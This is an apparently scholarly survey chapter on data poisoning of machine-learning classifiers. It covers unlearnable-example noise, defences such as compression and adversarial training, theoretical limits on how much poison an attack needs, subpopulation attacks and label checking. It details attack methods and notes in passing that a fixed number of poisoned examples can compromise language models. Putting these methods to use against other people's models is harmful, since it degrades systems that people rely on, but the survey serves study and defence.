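In 2021, Hanxun Huang and colleagues proposed *error-minimising noise* and called the resulting images *unlearnable examples*. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, describe the method as two nested minimisations of the same loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i)$$

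The owner alternates between them:

1. Train a surrogate on the noisy images for a fixed number of steps.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the noise on each image to lower its loss, cutting back any pixel change that exceeds the limit.
3. Repeat until the loss is close to zero.

The original explanation for why making training easier can sabotage it is incomplete. It was that an image with almost no loss has almost no gradient, so a network has nothing to learn from it. But the trainer's network starts with random parameters and a high loss, so it has to learn something before the loss falls.

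### Noise that raises the error

Fowl and colleagues took the opposite approach in the same year. Their *error-maximising noise* needs only one surrogate, trained on clean data and then left alone:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i\ell(f_{\theta_0}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the surrogate's fixed parameters. The noisy images are *adversarial examples*, which look normal but are misclassified by a trained network. In another version, the noise lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label. Suppose the owner adds noise to every dog photograph so that the surrogate classifies it as a parrot, then publishes the photographs with the correct label, "dog". A new network trained on them can learn to associate the parrot-like pattern with the label "dog", and may then classify a clean photograph of a parrot as a dog. According to Liu and colleagues, a 20-step search for the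 noise doesn't have this effect on training, but a 250-step search does.

*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on both kinds of noise and tested them on clean images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Clean training data | Error-minimising noise | Error-maximising noise |
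|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.1% | 26.5% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 75.2% | 12.3% | 33.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 1% | 69.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

These losses are much larger than the 14 points that a ResNet-18 lost to gradient canceling with 3% injected poison, but here the noise is on every training image.

The figures depend heavily on the training setup. In *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) measured 12.5% accuracy for error-maximising noise on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. Hapuarachchi and Xiong used a pretrained ResNet-50 and measured 76.6% for error-maximising noise and 30.8% for error-minimising noise. Error-maximising noise may have done much less damage in their test because a pretrained network already has useful features, though the networks also differed in other ways.

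### Learning the noise instead of the picture

In 2022, Da Yu and colleagues offered what became the main explanation. They found that a linear classifier could predict an image's class from its noise alone with more than 90% accuracy on the training set. The noise therefore gives the network a *shortcut*, a simple pattern that predicts the label. Once the network has learned it, the training loss is low, and further training does little to teach the network what a dog looks like.

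Noise this faint can matter because a network adds up many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose the owner picks a random pattern of plus and minus signs for one class and shifts each value by 8/255 in the direction of its sign. In a linear classifier whose weights match the pattern, the noise adds $3{,}072\times 8/255\approx 96$ to the score. If the values in the picture vary by about a quarter of the full range, the picture typically contributes only about 14 in either direction, because its values are unrelated to the signs and mostly cancel out.

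Da Yu and colleagues tested the idea by drawing random patterns for each class, without using a surrogate. These *synthetic* patterns worked about as well as the calculated noise, so easily separable noise is enough to spoil training. But noise doesn't have to be easily separable to work. A linear classifier can't separate *autoregressive* noise, in which a fixed rule generates each value from its neighbours, yet this noise lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 11%.

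An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that autoregressive noise still acts as a shortcut. They added noise from random training images to clean test images and checked whether the network's predictions followed the noise. With autoregressive noise, they did 99.5% of the time, so a deep network can evidently learn shortcuts that a linear classifier can't. The figure was only about 18% for *robust error-minimising noise*, a version made with a more resistant surrogate, even though this noise also ruins accuracy. It may work only in combination with the image it was made for, and the simple shortcut account doesn't explain it.

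If linear patterns are enough, the owner doesn't need a deep surrogate. Liu and colleagues train a linear classifier $f_{lin}$ on the clean images, then choose noise for each image that minimises

$$\lambda\,L_{CE}\big(f_{lin}(\delta_i),\,y_i\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{KL}\big(f_{lin}(x_i-\delta_i),\,u\big)$$

The first term is low when the noise alone predicts the label. The second is low when the classifier gives every class the same probability ($u$) for the altered image. Here $\lambda$ is 0.9. The owner publishes $x_i-\delta_i$, which contains the negative of each pattern, and a network can learn the negative as easily as the pattern itself.

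The method took 41 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about 28 minutes for error-minimising noise and 15 hours for the robust version. It lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.0% to 2.3% on ImageNet-100. It also worked on four other types of network, although one still reached 28.5% accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that all such noise works by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. Their evidence is that networks trained on partly noisy data are easier to fool with a simple adversarial attack that relies on the network being roughly linear around each image. This evidence is indirect, because a network can be easy to fool for other reasons.

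*Neural tangent* attacks come closer to solving the owner's original two-level problem. They use a formula for how a very wide network behaves after training, so the owner can calculate the effect of the noise without repeatedly training a surrogate. When they appeared, their advantage was that the noise worked on networks the owner knew nothing about. Hapuarachchi and Xiong conclude that several other methods now protect data better. In their test with the pretrained ResNet-50, neural tangent noise left accuracy at 55.3%, while changing the same single pixel in every image of a class left it at 32.2%.

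### What the trainer would notice

Training appears to go well because the loss falls and accuracy on the noisy data is high. Setting aside some of the same data as a test set may not reveal the problem, because those images carry the same kind of noise. In Liu and colleagues' test, a network trained on their noise gave the answer that matched the noise for 96% of unseen pictures. The problem shows up when the trainer tests the model on clean images from a trusted source, where accuracy is close to guessing.

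Someone who tests the model on clean images during training may also see accuracy rise early and then fall. Ye and colleagues found that a very small model similarly moved towards a good solution at first and then away from it.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong tried a check that needs no trusted images. They fitted logistic regression to the published images. On clean CIFAR-10 it fitted only 48% of the training labels, because a linear classifier can't recognise most objects, so a much higher figure is suspicious. The classifier fitted 99.98% of the labels with error-minimising noise and 76% with error-maximising noise, but only 49% with autoregressive noise, about the same as for clean data.

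### When some of the data is clean

The protection is strong only when every image has noise. Huang, Styborski and colleagues compared eight methods on CIFAR-10. With noise on 80% of the training images, accuracy on clean test images was between 85.7% and 88.1% for every method. With noise on all of them, it was between 10% and 33%.

The clean fifth of the data, 10,000 images, is enough to teach a network a lot. To see why the noise doesn't get in the way, write $g_c$ and $g_u$ for the average gradients of the loss on the clean and the noisy images, and $\alpha$ for the share of noisy images. After one small training step of size $\eta$, the loss on the clean images changes by about

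$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\,\big[\,\alpha\,g_c\cdot g_u+(1-\alpha)\,\|g_c\|^2\,\big]$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, $g_c\cdot g_u$ is zero, and the network learns from the clean images as it would without the noisy ones, but in smaller steps. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients were nearly at right angles after ten passes through the data. At the start they pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosines between 0.62 and 0.73, so the noisy images can help early in training.

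Judging by the accuracy figures, the noisy images helped training, but not much. Huang, Styborski and colleagues say that training on the mixture and training on its clean part alone gave similar results, but when 80% of the images were noisy, accuracy was 8–11 points higher with the mixture. Liu and colleagues estimate that adding 45,000 noisy images to a training set helps less than adding 5,000 clean ones.

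Whether this counts as failure depends on the owner's goal. An owner who hoped to wreck the trainer's model has failed if the trainer can find a modest amount of clean data elsewhere, but one who only wanted to keep their own pictures from being useful for training has mostly succeeded. Liu and colleagues also found that when they added noise to the pictures in only one class, accuracy fell mainly on that class, so someone who controls all the available pictures of one thing could achieve something like a subpopulation attack.

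Yu and Sakuma claim that adding noise to only part of the training data can still seriously harm the trained model. They argue that earlier methods fail because the owner tries to raise the loss on clean data while the trainer, who has some clean data, lowers it. In their *parameter matching attack*, the owner instead trains two surrogate models on a mixture of clean images and the owner's own images. For the first, the owner's images have random wrong labels; for the second, they have correct labels and added noise. At each training step, the owner adjusts the noise to bring the second surrogate's parameters closer to the first's. FLIP used the same distance measure to choose labels that imitate the effect of a backdoor, whereas this attack changes pixels to imitate the effect of wrong labels.

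The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where clean training gave about 94%. The owner didn't know which clean images the trainer had.

| Limit per pixel | 20% noisy | 40% noisy | 60% noisy | 80% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16 levels | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25 levels | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

The attack has almost no effect when each pixel can change by at most 8 levels, the usual limit. The claim holds only when the owner can change each pixel by up to 25 levels, about a tenth of the full range, and controls at least 40% of the training data. Under those conditions, the attack lowers accuracy more than earlier methods, which left it at 86% or more when 80% of the images were noisy, even though most of them were also allowed 25 levels. Huang, Styborski and colleagues reached 77% by training on only the clean fifth of CIFAR-10,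 so a trainer facing this attack would probably get higher accuracy by discarding the noisy images.

Poisoned images are easy to find if the trainer knows where each image came from. Yu and Sakuma trained a separate model on each source, and the model trained on the poisoned source always had low accuracy. They point out that the trainer then has to give up the data, which is what its owner wanted.

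### Removing the noise

A trainer who suspects noise can try to remove it before training. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the noise. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the strongest compression raised accuracy from 25% to 81% for error-minimising noise and from 13% to 77% for their own noise. Clean data compressed the same way gave 84%, down from 91%, so the noise kept little of its protective effect. Light compression was much less effective. Converting the pictures to greyscale defeated error-minimising noise completely, giving 89% accuracy, but accuracy with error-maximising noise was only 19%.

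Adversarial training works differently. At every step, the trainer first changes each image slightly to make the network's loss as high as possible, then trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|r_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\;\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+r_i),\,y_i)$$

If the trainer's changes $r_i$ can cancel the owner's noise $\delta_i$, the noise no longer predicts the label reliably and the network has to use the picture. Searching for $r_i$ makes training several times slower.

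Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested both countermeasures on CIFAR-10, with $\rho$ set to 4 levels. They combined strong JPEG compression with greyscale. The last column shows *self-supervised* learning, in which a network first learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture.

| Noise | Ordinary training | Compression and greyscale | Adversarial training | Self-supervised learning |
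|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 82% | 90% | 91% |
| Error-minimising | 33% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Error-maximising | 12% | 81% | 86% | 76% |
| Synthetic patterns | 21% | 79% | 86% | 89% |
| Autoregressive | 11% | 83% | 73% | 87% |
| Robust error-minimising | 19% | 80% | 34% | 87% |
| One pixel | 27% | 72% | 20% | 88% |
| Class-wise blur | 22% | 22% | 49% | 67% |
| Imperfect restoration | 10% | 29% | 32% | 43% |

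Most of the noise fails against at least two of the three defences. Robust error-minimising noise has some resistance to adversarial training because the owner creates it with an adversarially trained surrogate. However, when Liu and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 4 levels to 8, the accuracy of models trained on data with this noise rose from 43% to 83%. The one-pixel method survives adversarial training because it changes its pixel by more than the trainer's search can undo, but pasting patches of one training image into another brought accuracy back to 85%.

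The two methods at the bottom of the table hold up best. In class-wise blur, the owner passes all images of a class through the same random filter. The blur affects the whole picture, so it survives cropping and compression. *Imperfect restoration*, Huang, Styborski and colleagues' own method, then tries to undo the blur. For each class, it fits a second filter that predicts every original pixel from the blurred patch around it, minimising squared error. The restored picture is sharper but keeps small class-specific traces that a network can learn. The restored pictures scored 0.78 on SSIM, a measure of image similarity for which 1 means identical, and the blurred ones scored 0.56.

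This resistance probably comes partly from making larger changes to the images. Liu and colleagues calculate that class-wise blur changes CIFAR-10 pixels by an average of 22 levels. When they limited the change to 8 levels, accuracy under ordinary training rose back to 87%. Huang, Styborski and colleagues compare their image quality only with class-wise blur, not with noise that stays within 8 levels, so it isn't clear how well imperfect restoration would work under that limit. Like other methods, it is also less effective when some of the images are clean, and accuracy was 86% when a fifth of them were.

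### Training for a different purpose

All this noise depends on the owner correctly guessing what the trainer will use the pictures for, because a pattern that predicts the label "dog" is a shortcut only for a network trained to predict that label.

Ye and colleagues trained networks on Taskonomy, a dataset for many visual tasks, to classify scenes, find keypoints, estimate depth and divide pictures into regions all at once. Error-minimising, one-pixel and autoregressive noise hardly affected the results, and even scene classification suffered little. Calculating error-minimising noise from the combined losses of several tasks didn't make it effective. Ye and colleagues suggest that the tasks pull the network's parameters in different directions, so noise that stops a parameter from learning one task may not stop it from learning another.

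They also argue that low test accuracy doesn't prove that data is unlearnable. They propose counting the parameters that still have a substantial effect on the training loss, and comparing that count with the count for a network trained on clean data. On CIFAR-10, error-minimising noise cut the count to 19% of the clean-data level, while error-maximising noise raised it to 164%. In their view, a network trained on error-maximising noise still learns, but it learns the wrong things. On ImageNet-100, however, five of the six methods they tested left more such parameters than clean training, and test accuracy was still 5% or less for all of them. The count may help explain how a network fails, but the data would be useless either way to a trainer who needs a working classifier.

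## How much poison does each goal need?

The attacks described so far range from poisoning one photograph to adding faint noise to every image in a dataset. Much of this difference comes from the attacker's goal, which we can illustrate with a classifier that learns only two numbers.

A *nearest-centroid classifier* averages the training examples in each class to find that class's centroid, then gives a new input the label of the nearest centroid. Suppose each input is a single number and the training set has 100 examples of each of two classes. The "−" examples average −1, the "+" examples average +1, and each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The boundary is halfway between the averages, at 0, and about 2.3% of new inputs fall on the wrong side of it.

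An attacker now adds $k$ poisons at position $p$, all labelled "+". They pull the "+" centroid towards $p$, and the boundary moves to

$$t=-\frac{k\,(1-p)}{2\,(100+k)}$$

| Poisons | Boundary | Error on new inputs | Distance from the "+" average | Answer for a "−" input at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.3% | | "−" |
| 20 at −10 | −0.917 | 22% | 22 standard deviations | "+" |
| 20 at −0.5 | −0.125 | 2.6% | 3 standard deviations | "+" |

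The poisons at −10 do serious damage, but anybody who plotted the data would see them. The poisons at −0.5 look much more ordinary and barely change the error rate, so they fail as an availability attack. They succeed as a targeted attack on the input at −0.1 because they move the boundary past it, and sixteen of them would have been enough to do that.

Two poisons at −10 would also flip that target, so a targeted attacker can choose between a few conspicuous poisons and a larger number of ordinary-looking ones. An availability attacker has less choice, because poisons at −0.5 can't move the "+" centroid beyond −0.5, however many they add. This limits the boundary to −0.75 and the error rate to about 15%. The number of poisons a targeted attacker needs also depends on the target's position. Flipping an input at −0.3 takes 67 poisons at −0.5, and no number of poisons at −0.5 can flip an input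 at −0.8.

### One poison set for all inputs, or one for each

An availability attacker has to choose a single set of poisons that damages as many inputs as possible. A targeted attacker knows the target first and can design the poisons for it. Write $f_P$ for the model trained on the clean data and the poisons $P$, and $B$ for all the poison sets that the budget allows. Then

$$\max_{P\in B}\;\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f_P(x)\neq y\big]\;\;\le\;\;\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f_P(x)\neq y\ \text{for some}\ P\in B\big]$$

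The left side is the error rate under the most harmful single poison set. The right side is the share of inputs that an attacker could make the model misclassify by using a different poison set for each input. The right side can't be smaller than the left, because every input misclassified under the single set also counts on the right.

Suppose the attacker in the centroid example can add either 20 "+" poisons at −0.5 or 20 "−" poisons at 0.5. Each set alone gives an error rate of 2.6%. The first set threatens "−" inputs just below 0 and the second threatens "+" inputs just above 0, so an attacker who sees the target before choosing a set puts 4.0% of inputs at risk. The difference is small because the boundary can only move left or right.

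The gap between the amounts of poison needed for availability and targeted attacks becomes much larger when a model learns many things separately. For example, a model might divide 10,000 training examples into 100 equal groups and give each input the most common label in its group. Relabelling 51 of the 100 examples in one group (0.51% of all the data) reverses the model's answer for that group. An availability attacker who does this raises the error rate by 1 percentage point. A targeted attacker can use the same number of labels to change the answer for any chosen input, by attacking the group that contains it.

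### The limit under malicious noise

Learning theorists studied untargeted corruption first. In 1985, Leslie Valiant proposed a model later called *malicious noise*. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) studied how much of this noise any learner can tolerate. In this model, each training example is genuine with probability $1-\eta$. With probability $\eta$, an adversary supplies an example with any content and label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the data distribution and the learner's internal state.

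According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, no learner can guarantee an error rate of $\varepsilon$, however much data it has, once

$$\eta\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Suppose two possible rules disagree only on a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. Genuine examples of those inputs arrive at a rate of $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$, and the adversary can send the same inputs with the opposite label at a rate of $\eta$. When the two rates are equal, the data support both rules equally, and collecting more examples doesn't help. The limit is therefore the value of $\eta$ at which $(1-\eta)\varepsilon=\eta$.

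Equivalently, a share $\eta$ of poison can force even the best learner to an error rate of about $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is 1.01% for 1% poison and 11.1% for 10%. Random label errors do far less harm, since their limit for two classes is 50%.

These figures are lower bounds on the damage for the most difficult problems, and the damage to ordinary training can be much greater. Gradient canceling with a 3% budget lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about 23 points, whereas the formula gives about 3 points. Developers choose ordinary training methods for their performance on clean data, not for resistance to an adversary.

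### Targeted attacks and flexible models

In the targeted case, the damage also depends on how flexible the model is. Theorists measure flexibility with the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*, the largest number of inputs that models of a given kind can label in every possible way.

A threshold on a line that always labels inputs to its right "+" can give a single input either label, but it can't label the left of two inputs "+" and the right one "−", so its VC dimension is 1. A straight boundary in a plane can label three inputs in all eight ways if they don't all lie on one line, but it can't label any four in all sixteen ways, so its VC dimension is 3. The model with 100 groups can give each group either label, so its VC dimension is 100.

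Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, let the attacker replace a share $\eta$ of the training set after seeing both the data and the target. They assume that some model of the given kind fits the clean data perfectly. If $d$ is the VC dimension, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is then

$$\varepsilon=\Theta(\eta\,d)$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". The error here is the share of targets on which the attacker can force a mistake, the right side of the earlier inequality.

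The factor $d$ appears because the attacker can reuse the same budget for every target. Suppose a dataset contains $d$ kinds of rare input, each making up a share $\eta$ of the examples, and the learner can't infer one kind's label from another's. The attacker can replace every example of any one kind, so all the rare kinds are at risk, and together they make up $\eta d$ of all inputs. Under malicious noise, the attacker has to divide the same budget among them. The VC dimension $d$ doesn't appear in the malicious-noise limit, although it affects how much data a learner needs. When the noise is $\Delta$ below the limit, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a minimum on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2+d/\Delta$ examples.

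The rule roughly fits one earlier result. The linear classifier in Shafahi and colleagues' single-poison attack had 2,048 features, so its VC dimension was 2,049. One poison among 1,801 examples gives $\eta d\approx1.1$, which is high enough to put every input at risk. The attack succeeded every time.

However, the formula can't predict how many poisons a real attack needs. Hanneke and colleagues report a large gap between the constants in their upper and lower bounds, and their lower bound on the error never exceeds 1%. The lower bound also holds for specially constructed data, which may be much easier to poison than photographs. Deep networks have such a high VC dimension that $\eta d$ is above 1 for almost any budget, so the upper bound doesn't limit the error.

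### When the labels are already noisy

Targeted attacks need less poison when even the best model makes mistakes on clean data. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and has to predict one more. If it always predicts the more common side, it is wrong 50% of the time, and no other strategy does better. But the number of heads usually differs from 5,000 by only about 50. An attacker who knows the result of the target toss and can change 100 of the 10,000, or 1%, can therefore make the learner wrong about 98% of the time by making the wrong side more common.

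Every deterministic learner, one that always produces the same model from the same data, has this weakness. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner can avoid it by choosing its model partly at random, with better-fitting models more likely. Its error then exceeds that of the best possible model by about $\sqrt{\eta d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no learner can do substantially better. The result holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices before designing the poisons.

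The square root comes from how quickly a useful learner's predictions must change as the share of heads rises. With $\eta=1\%$, $\sqrt\eta$ is 0.1. The learner should nearly always predict tails for a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, and nearly always predict heads for one that lands heads 60% of the time. If we divide that range into ten steps of 2 percentage points, the chance of predicting heads must rise by about 0.1 in at least one step. An attacker who can move the apparent share of heads by 1 point in either direction can exploit that whole rise if the coin is in the middle of the step.

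With $d$ coins, the attacker can put all the poison into the tosses of the target coin. If these tosses make up $1/d$ of the data, a poisoned fraction of $\eta$ overall becomes $\eta d$ for that coin, as with the group of 100 examples.

### The lethal dose

VC dimension describes a kind of model and ignores how easy a particular input is. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a rule for single inputs. If the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict an input correctly, then no defence for a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate more than about

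$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisons, up to a constant factor. If 1,000 clean examples are enough and the training set has 50,000, the lethal dose is on the order of 50. The attacker can insert and remove examples, so changing one label counts as two alterations.

Intuitively, a random sample of $n$ examples from such a dataset contains about one poison on average. Wang and colleagues support this intuition by considering two possible data distributions with different correct answers on the target. If the distributions differ by a share $\delta$, a learner needs at least about $1/\delta$ examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make a dataset from one look exactly like a dataset from the other by altering $\delta N$ of its $N$ examples.

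They prove the rule for several simple problems. In one, the learner has to memorise a separate label for each of $m$ inputs. It needs about $m$ examples to see the target, and the attacker can defeat any defence by altering about $N/m$ of the $N$ training examples. In another, the learner is given the groups of inputs and only has to match $k$ groups with $k$ labels. It then needs about $k$ examples, and the attacker has to alter about $N/k$.

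The conjecture implies that inputs that are easy to learn are hard to poison. Wang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a 1 is usually easier to recognise than an 8. The implication agrees with Xu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where attacks succeeded less often on images that networks learned early and kept getting right.

The conjecture doesn't seem to hold when labels are very noisy. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, it takes about 7,000 tosses to tell with 95% confidence that it favours heads. For a million tosses, the conjecture would put the lethal dose on the order of 150, but the attacker would have to turn about 10,000 heads into tails before heads stopped being more common. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the coin gets closer to fair. The two problems described above avoid this difficulty because each input has exactly one correct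 label.

The rule also predicts that the lethal dose grows in proportion to the dataset, so the share of poison needed stays the same. Experiments on language models have instead found that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough, regardless of dataset size. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the conjecture limits how much poison the best defence could tolerate, and ordinary training may tolerate far less.

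Adding up the lethal doses of separate inputs wouldn't reliably estimate how much poison an availability attack needs. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* points out that different inputs may need different poison sets, and one set may not be able to affect them all.

### Poisoning a group

In a subpopulation attack, one set of poisons has to work on many similar inputs. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who can add examples but can't see the training set. The attacker has other data of the same kind and, in most tests, knows the design of the victim's network. The attack has three steps:

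1. Divide the attacker's own data into groups, either by recorded characteristics such as age and education or by clustering examples that lie close together in feature space.
2. Choose one group.
3. Add examples from that group to the victim's training set, all with the same wrong label.

The table shows results for clustering into 100 groups, with about as many poisons as the group had members in the training set. Extra error is the rise in the error rate on test data that the attacker had not used. Each row averages the five groups with the most extra error.

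| Data and model | Poisons | Relative to clean data | Extra error in the group | Extra error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 121 | 0.5% | 33 points | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 181 | 0.7% | 62 points | 1.3 points |
| Faces, last layer trained | 48 | 0.7% | 13 points | 0.3 points |
| Faces, all layers trained | 38 | 0.5% | 39 points | 2.9 points |
| Film reviews, last layers trained | 171 | 1.4% | 3 points | −0.3 points |
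| Film reviews, all layers trained | 136 | 1.1% | 13 points | 0.5 points |

The models recognised gender in faces and told positive film reviews from negative ones. In each pair, the model with more adjustable parameters lost more accuracy on the group. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more boundaries specific to one group. The same flexibility had helped the victim in availability attacks.

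These are the worst results from many groups, so they overstate the damage to a typical one. With 100 groups, each has only about 100 test images on CIFAR-10 and 60 on the face dataset. Picking the highest figures after the test therefore favours groups that did badly by chance. The attack was also much weaker when the attacker formed the groups with a different type of network from the victim's, adding about 16 points of error for the large CIFAR-10 network.

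Groups chosen by recorded characteristics were usually harder to attack, but the results show who might be harmed. In the census data, adding two poisoned examples for each group member cut accuracy for Black women with a high-school education from 91.4% to 76.7%. In the face data, the most vulnerable group was Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, for whom accuracy fell from 100% to 60%.

An attacker with a fixed list of targets also does better when the targets are similar. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching against 30 CIFAR-10 images at once, with a budget of 1%. The attack changed the answers for 13% of the targets when all 30 came from one cluster and 7% when they were random images from one class. Gradient matching had succeeded more often against single targets, although under different conditions, so a poison set evidently becomes less effective as it has to cover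 more targets.

### Why some groups can't be defended

Jagielski and colleagues also prove an impossibility result. They assume that the data consist of $k$ separate groups and that the learner is *locally dependent*, which means that it chooses each group's label using only the labels in that group. For any training set of $n$ examples, an attacker can then change the answer for some group by adding at most

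$$\frac{n}{k}$$

poisons. The proof takes the smallest group, which can't have more than $n/k$ members, and adds a copy of each member with the opposite label. Half the labels in the group now support each answer, and nothing in the data shows which half is genuine.

If one group is much smaller than average, the attack needs even fewer poisons. In the paper's example, 1,000 data points fall into five groups, and the smallest group makes up 1% of the distribution. The general formula gives an upper limit of 200 poisons, but 20 are enough with a probability of over 99%.

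Real networks don't meet the assumption exactly. Even with two poisons for each member of the group, no group's accuracy fell to zero, so the networks must have been using information from outside the group. The result also covers only defences that rely on the training data. A developer with a small set of human-checked examples can tell which half of the labels is right, provided the set includes the group under attack.

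### Poisoning one class

A whole class is a larger group and shares more features with the rest of the data. In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao (2020) tried to make a network misclassify trucks without reducing its accuracy on the other nine classes of CIFAR-10. The victim fine-tuned an already trained network on a small dataset, half of which was poison.

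| Attack | Accuracy lost on trucks | Largest loss on another class |
|---|---|---|
| Flip only the truck labels | 8 points | 3 points |
| Flip the labels of all the poisons | 18 points | 33 points |
| Alter the images, label trucks "airplane" | 51 points | 5 points |

The first attack was too weak, and the second caused more errors on deer than on trucks. The third used the same number of images from every class. In the truck images, the attacker changed the pixels to strengthen the features that the network associated with trucks and weaken those associated with airplanes, then labelled the images "airplane". In the other images, the attacker strengthened the features of the correct class and kept the correct label, so that the network would still classify those classes correctly while it learned to classify trucks as airplanes.

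The experiment poisoned half the data, which is a very large share, and started from an already trained network, so it doesn't show how little poison an attacker would need to remove a class from a large dataset. It is mainly useful for showing that an attacker may need most of the poisons to limit the damage elsewhere.

### How little overall accuracy may change

If a group makes up a share $s$ of the test set, overall accuracy falls by

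$$s\times(\text{loss in the group})+(1-s)\times(\text{loss elsewhere})$$

When the harm stays inside the group, the second term is zero and the total can't exceed $s$. Trucks are a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a loss of 51 points on trucks alone lowers overall accuracy by 5.1 points. Misclassifying one target in a test set of 10,000 images lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.01 points, and the target probably isn't in the test set.

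A targeted attack can lower overall accuracy more through errors outside the targeted group than through errors within it. In Jagielski and colleagues' attack on the large CIFAR-10 network, the worst-hit groups made up about 0.7% of the data. Losing 62 points of accuracy on such a group lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.5 points, while the 1.3 points of extra error on the rest of the data lower it by almost 1.3.

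In the preprint *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) uses the same arithmetic to argue that attacks on rare classes are invisible in overall accuracy. The study's network identifies vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at intersections in Melbourne, of which 84.4% are of cars and 2.7% are of trucks. Dahme changed the labels of 48 trucks in the training data to "car". The poisoned network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs, and its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without poisoning.

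The budget was only 0.5% of the dataset, but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set.

The small number of trucks can't by itself explain why accuracy didn't change. If the clean network had recognised every truck, misclassifying 95.7% of them would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, to 85.0%. Dahme's calculation, which rounds the share of trucks up to 3%, gives a maximum fall of 2.9 points. Either the poisoned network gained about as many correct answers on other vehicles as it lost on trucks, or the clean network already misclassified most trucks.

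Several details support the second explanation. A network that always answered "car" would be right 84.4% of the time, and the clean network was only 3.2 points better. If the clean network recognised every car, it recognised only about a fifth of the other vehicles. The success rate also stayed almost the same when the number of flipped labels doubled to 96, and was the same again at a reported 192, which is more than the number of trucks in the training set. After the first 48 flips, correctly labelled trucks still outnumbered mislabelled ones by nearly three to one.

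Dahme reports that the clean network labeled about 0% of trucks as cars. It might have mistaken them for buses instead, but the paper doesn't give the network's accuracy on each class before poisoning, so we can't tell how many correct answers the attack changed.

The preprint also defines the limit by the class's share of the training data, but it actually depends on the class's share of the test set, which a developer can choose. On a test set with equal numbers of all six kinds of vehicle, a network that went from recognising every truck to recognising none would lose 16.7 percentage points of accuracy.

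## What can a defender see in the training data?

A developer who watches only overall accuracy would miss most targeted and subpopulation attacks. The alternative is *data sanitization*, which means looking for suspicious examples and deleting them before training. A defender can have people check the labels, delete examples that lie far from the rest of their class, or compare each label with those of the most similar examples. How well each check works depends on how the attacker made the poisoned examples.

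### Checking labels by eye

A flipped label contradicts its input. Anybody who looks at a photograph of a dog labelled "parrot" can see the mistake, so a defender who could afford to check every label would find nearly all the flips. Most can afford only a sample. Suppose an attacker has flipped 50 labels out of 50,000 and a careful annotator checks 500 at random. The chance that the sample contains even one flip is

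$$1-(1-0.001)^{500}\approx 39\%$$

Ordinary datasets also contain honest labeling mistakes. If 1% of the other labels are wrong, the sample will contain about five honest errors and probably no flips. Even if it contains a flip, the defender can't tell from the wrong label alone whether someone changed it deliberately.

Larger attacks are easier to notice, especially if the defender counts the errors in each class separately. When Dey and Islam reproduced the label-only backdoor attack FLIP, 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels were on images of trucks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks, so about a quarter had the wrong label, and an annotator who checked 20 of them would expect to find about five errors. The pattern would have stood out less if the attacker had relabelled dogs as cats, because honest annotators sometimes confuse the two.

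Clean-label poisons pass this check unless the annotator notices that the input was altered. *SAGE* cites an earlier study of 16 attacks, in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered inputs and correct labels. Cruder poisons, such as an email with a dictionary pasted into it or some of Shafahi and colleagues' distorted frog images, are easier to spot.

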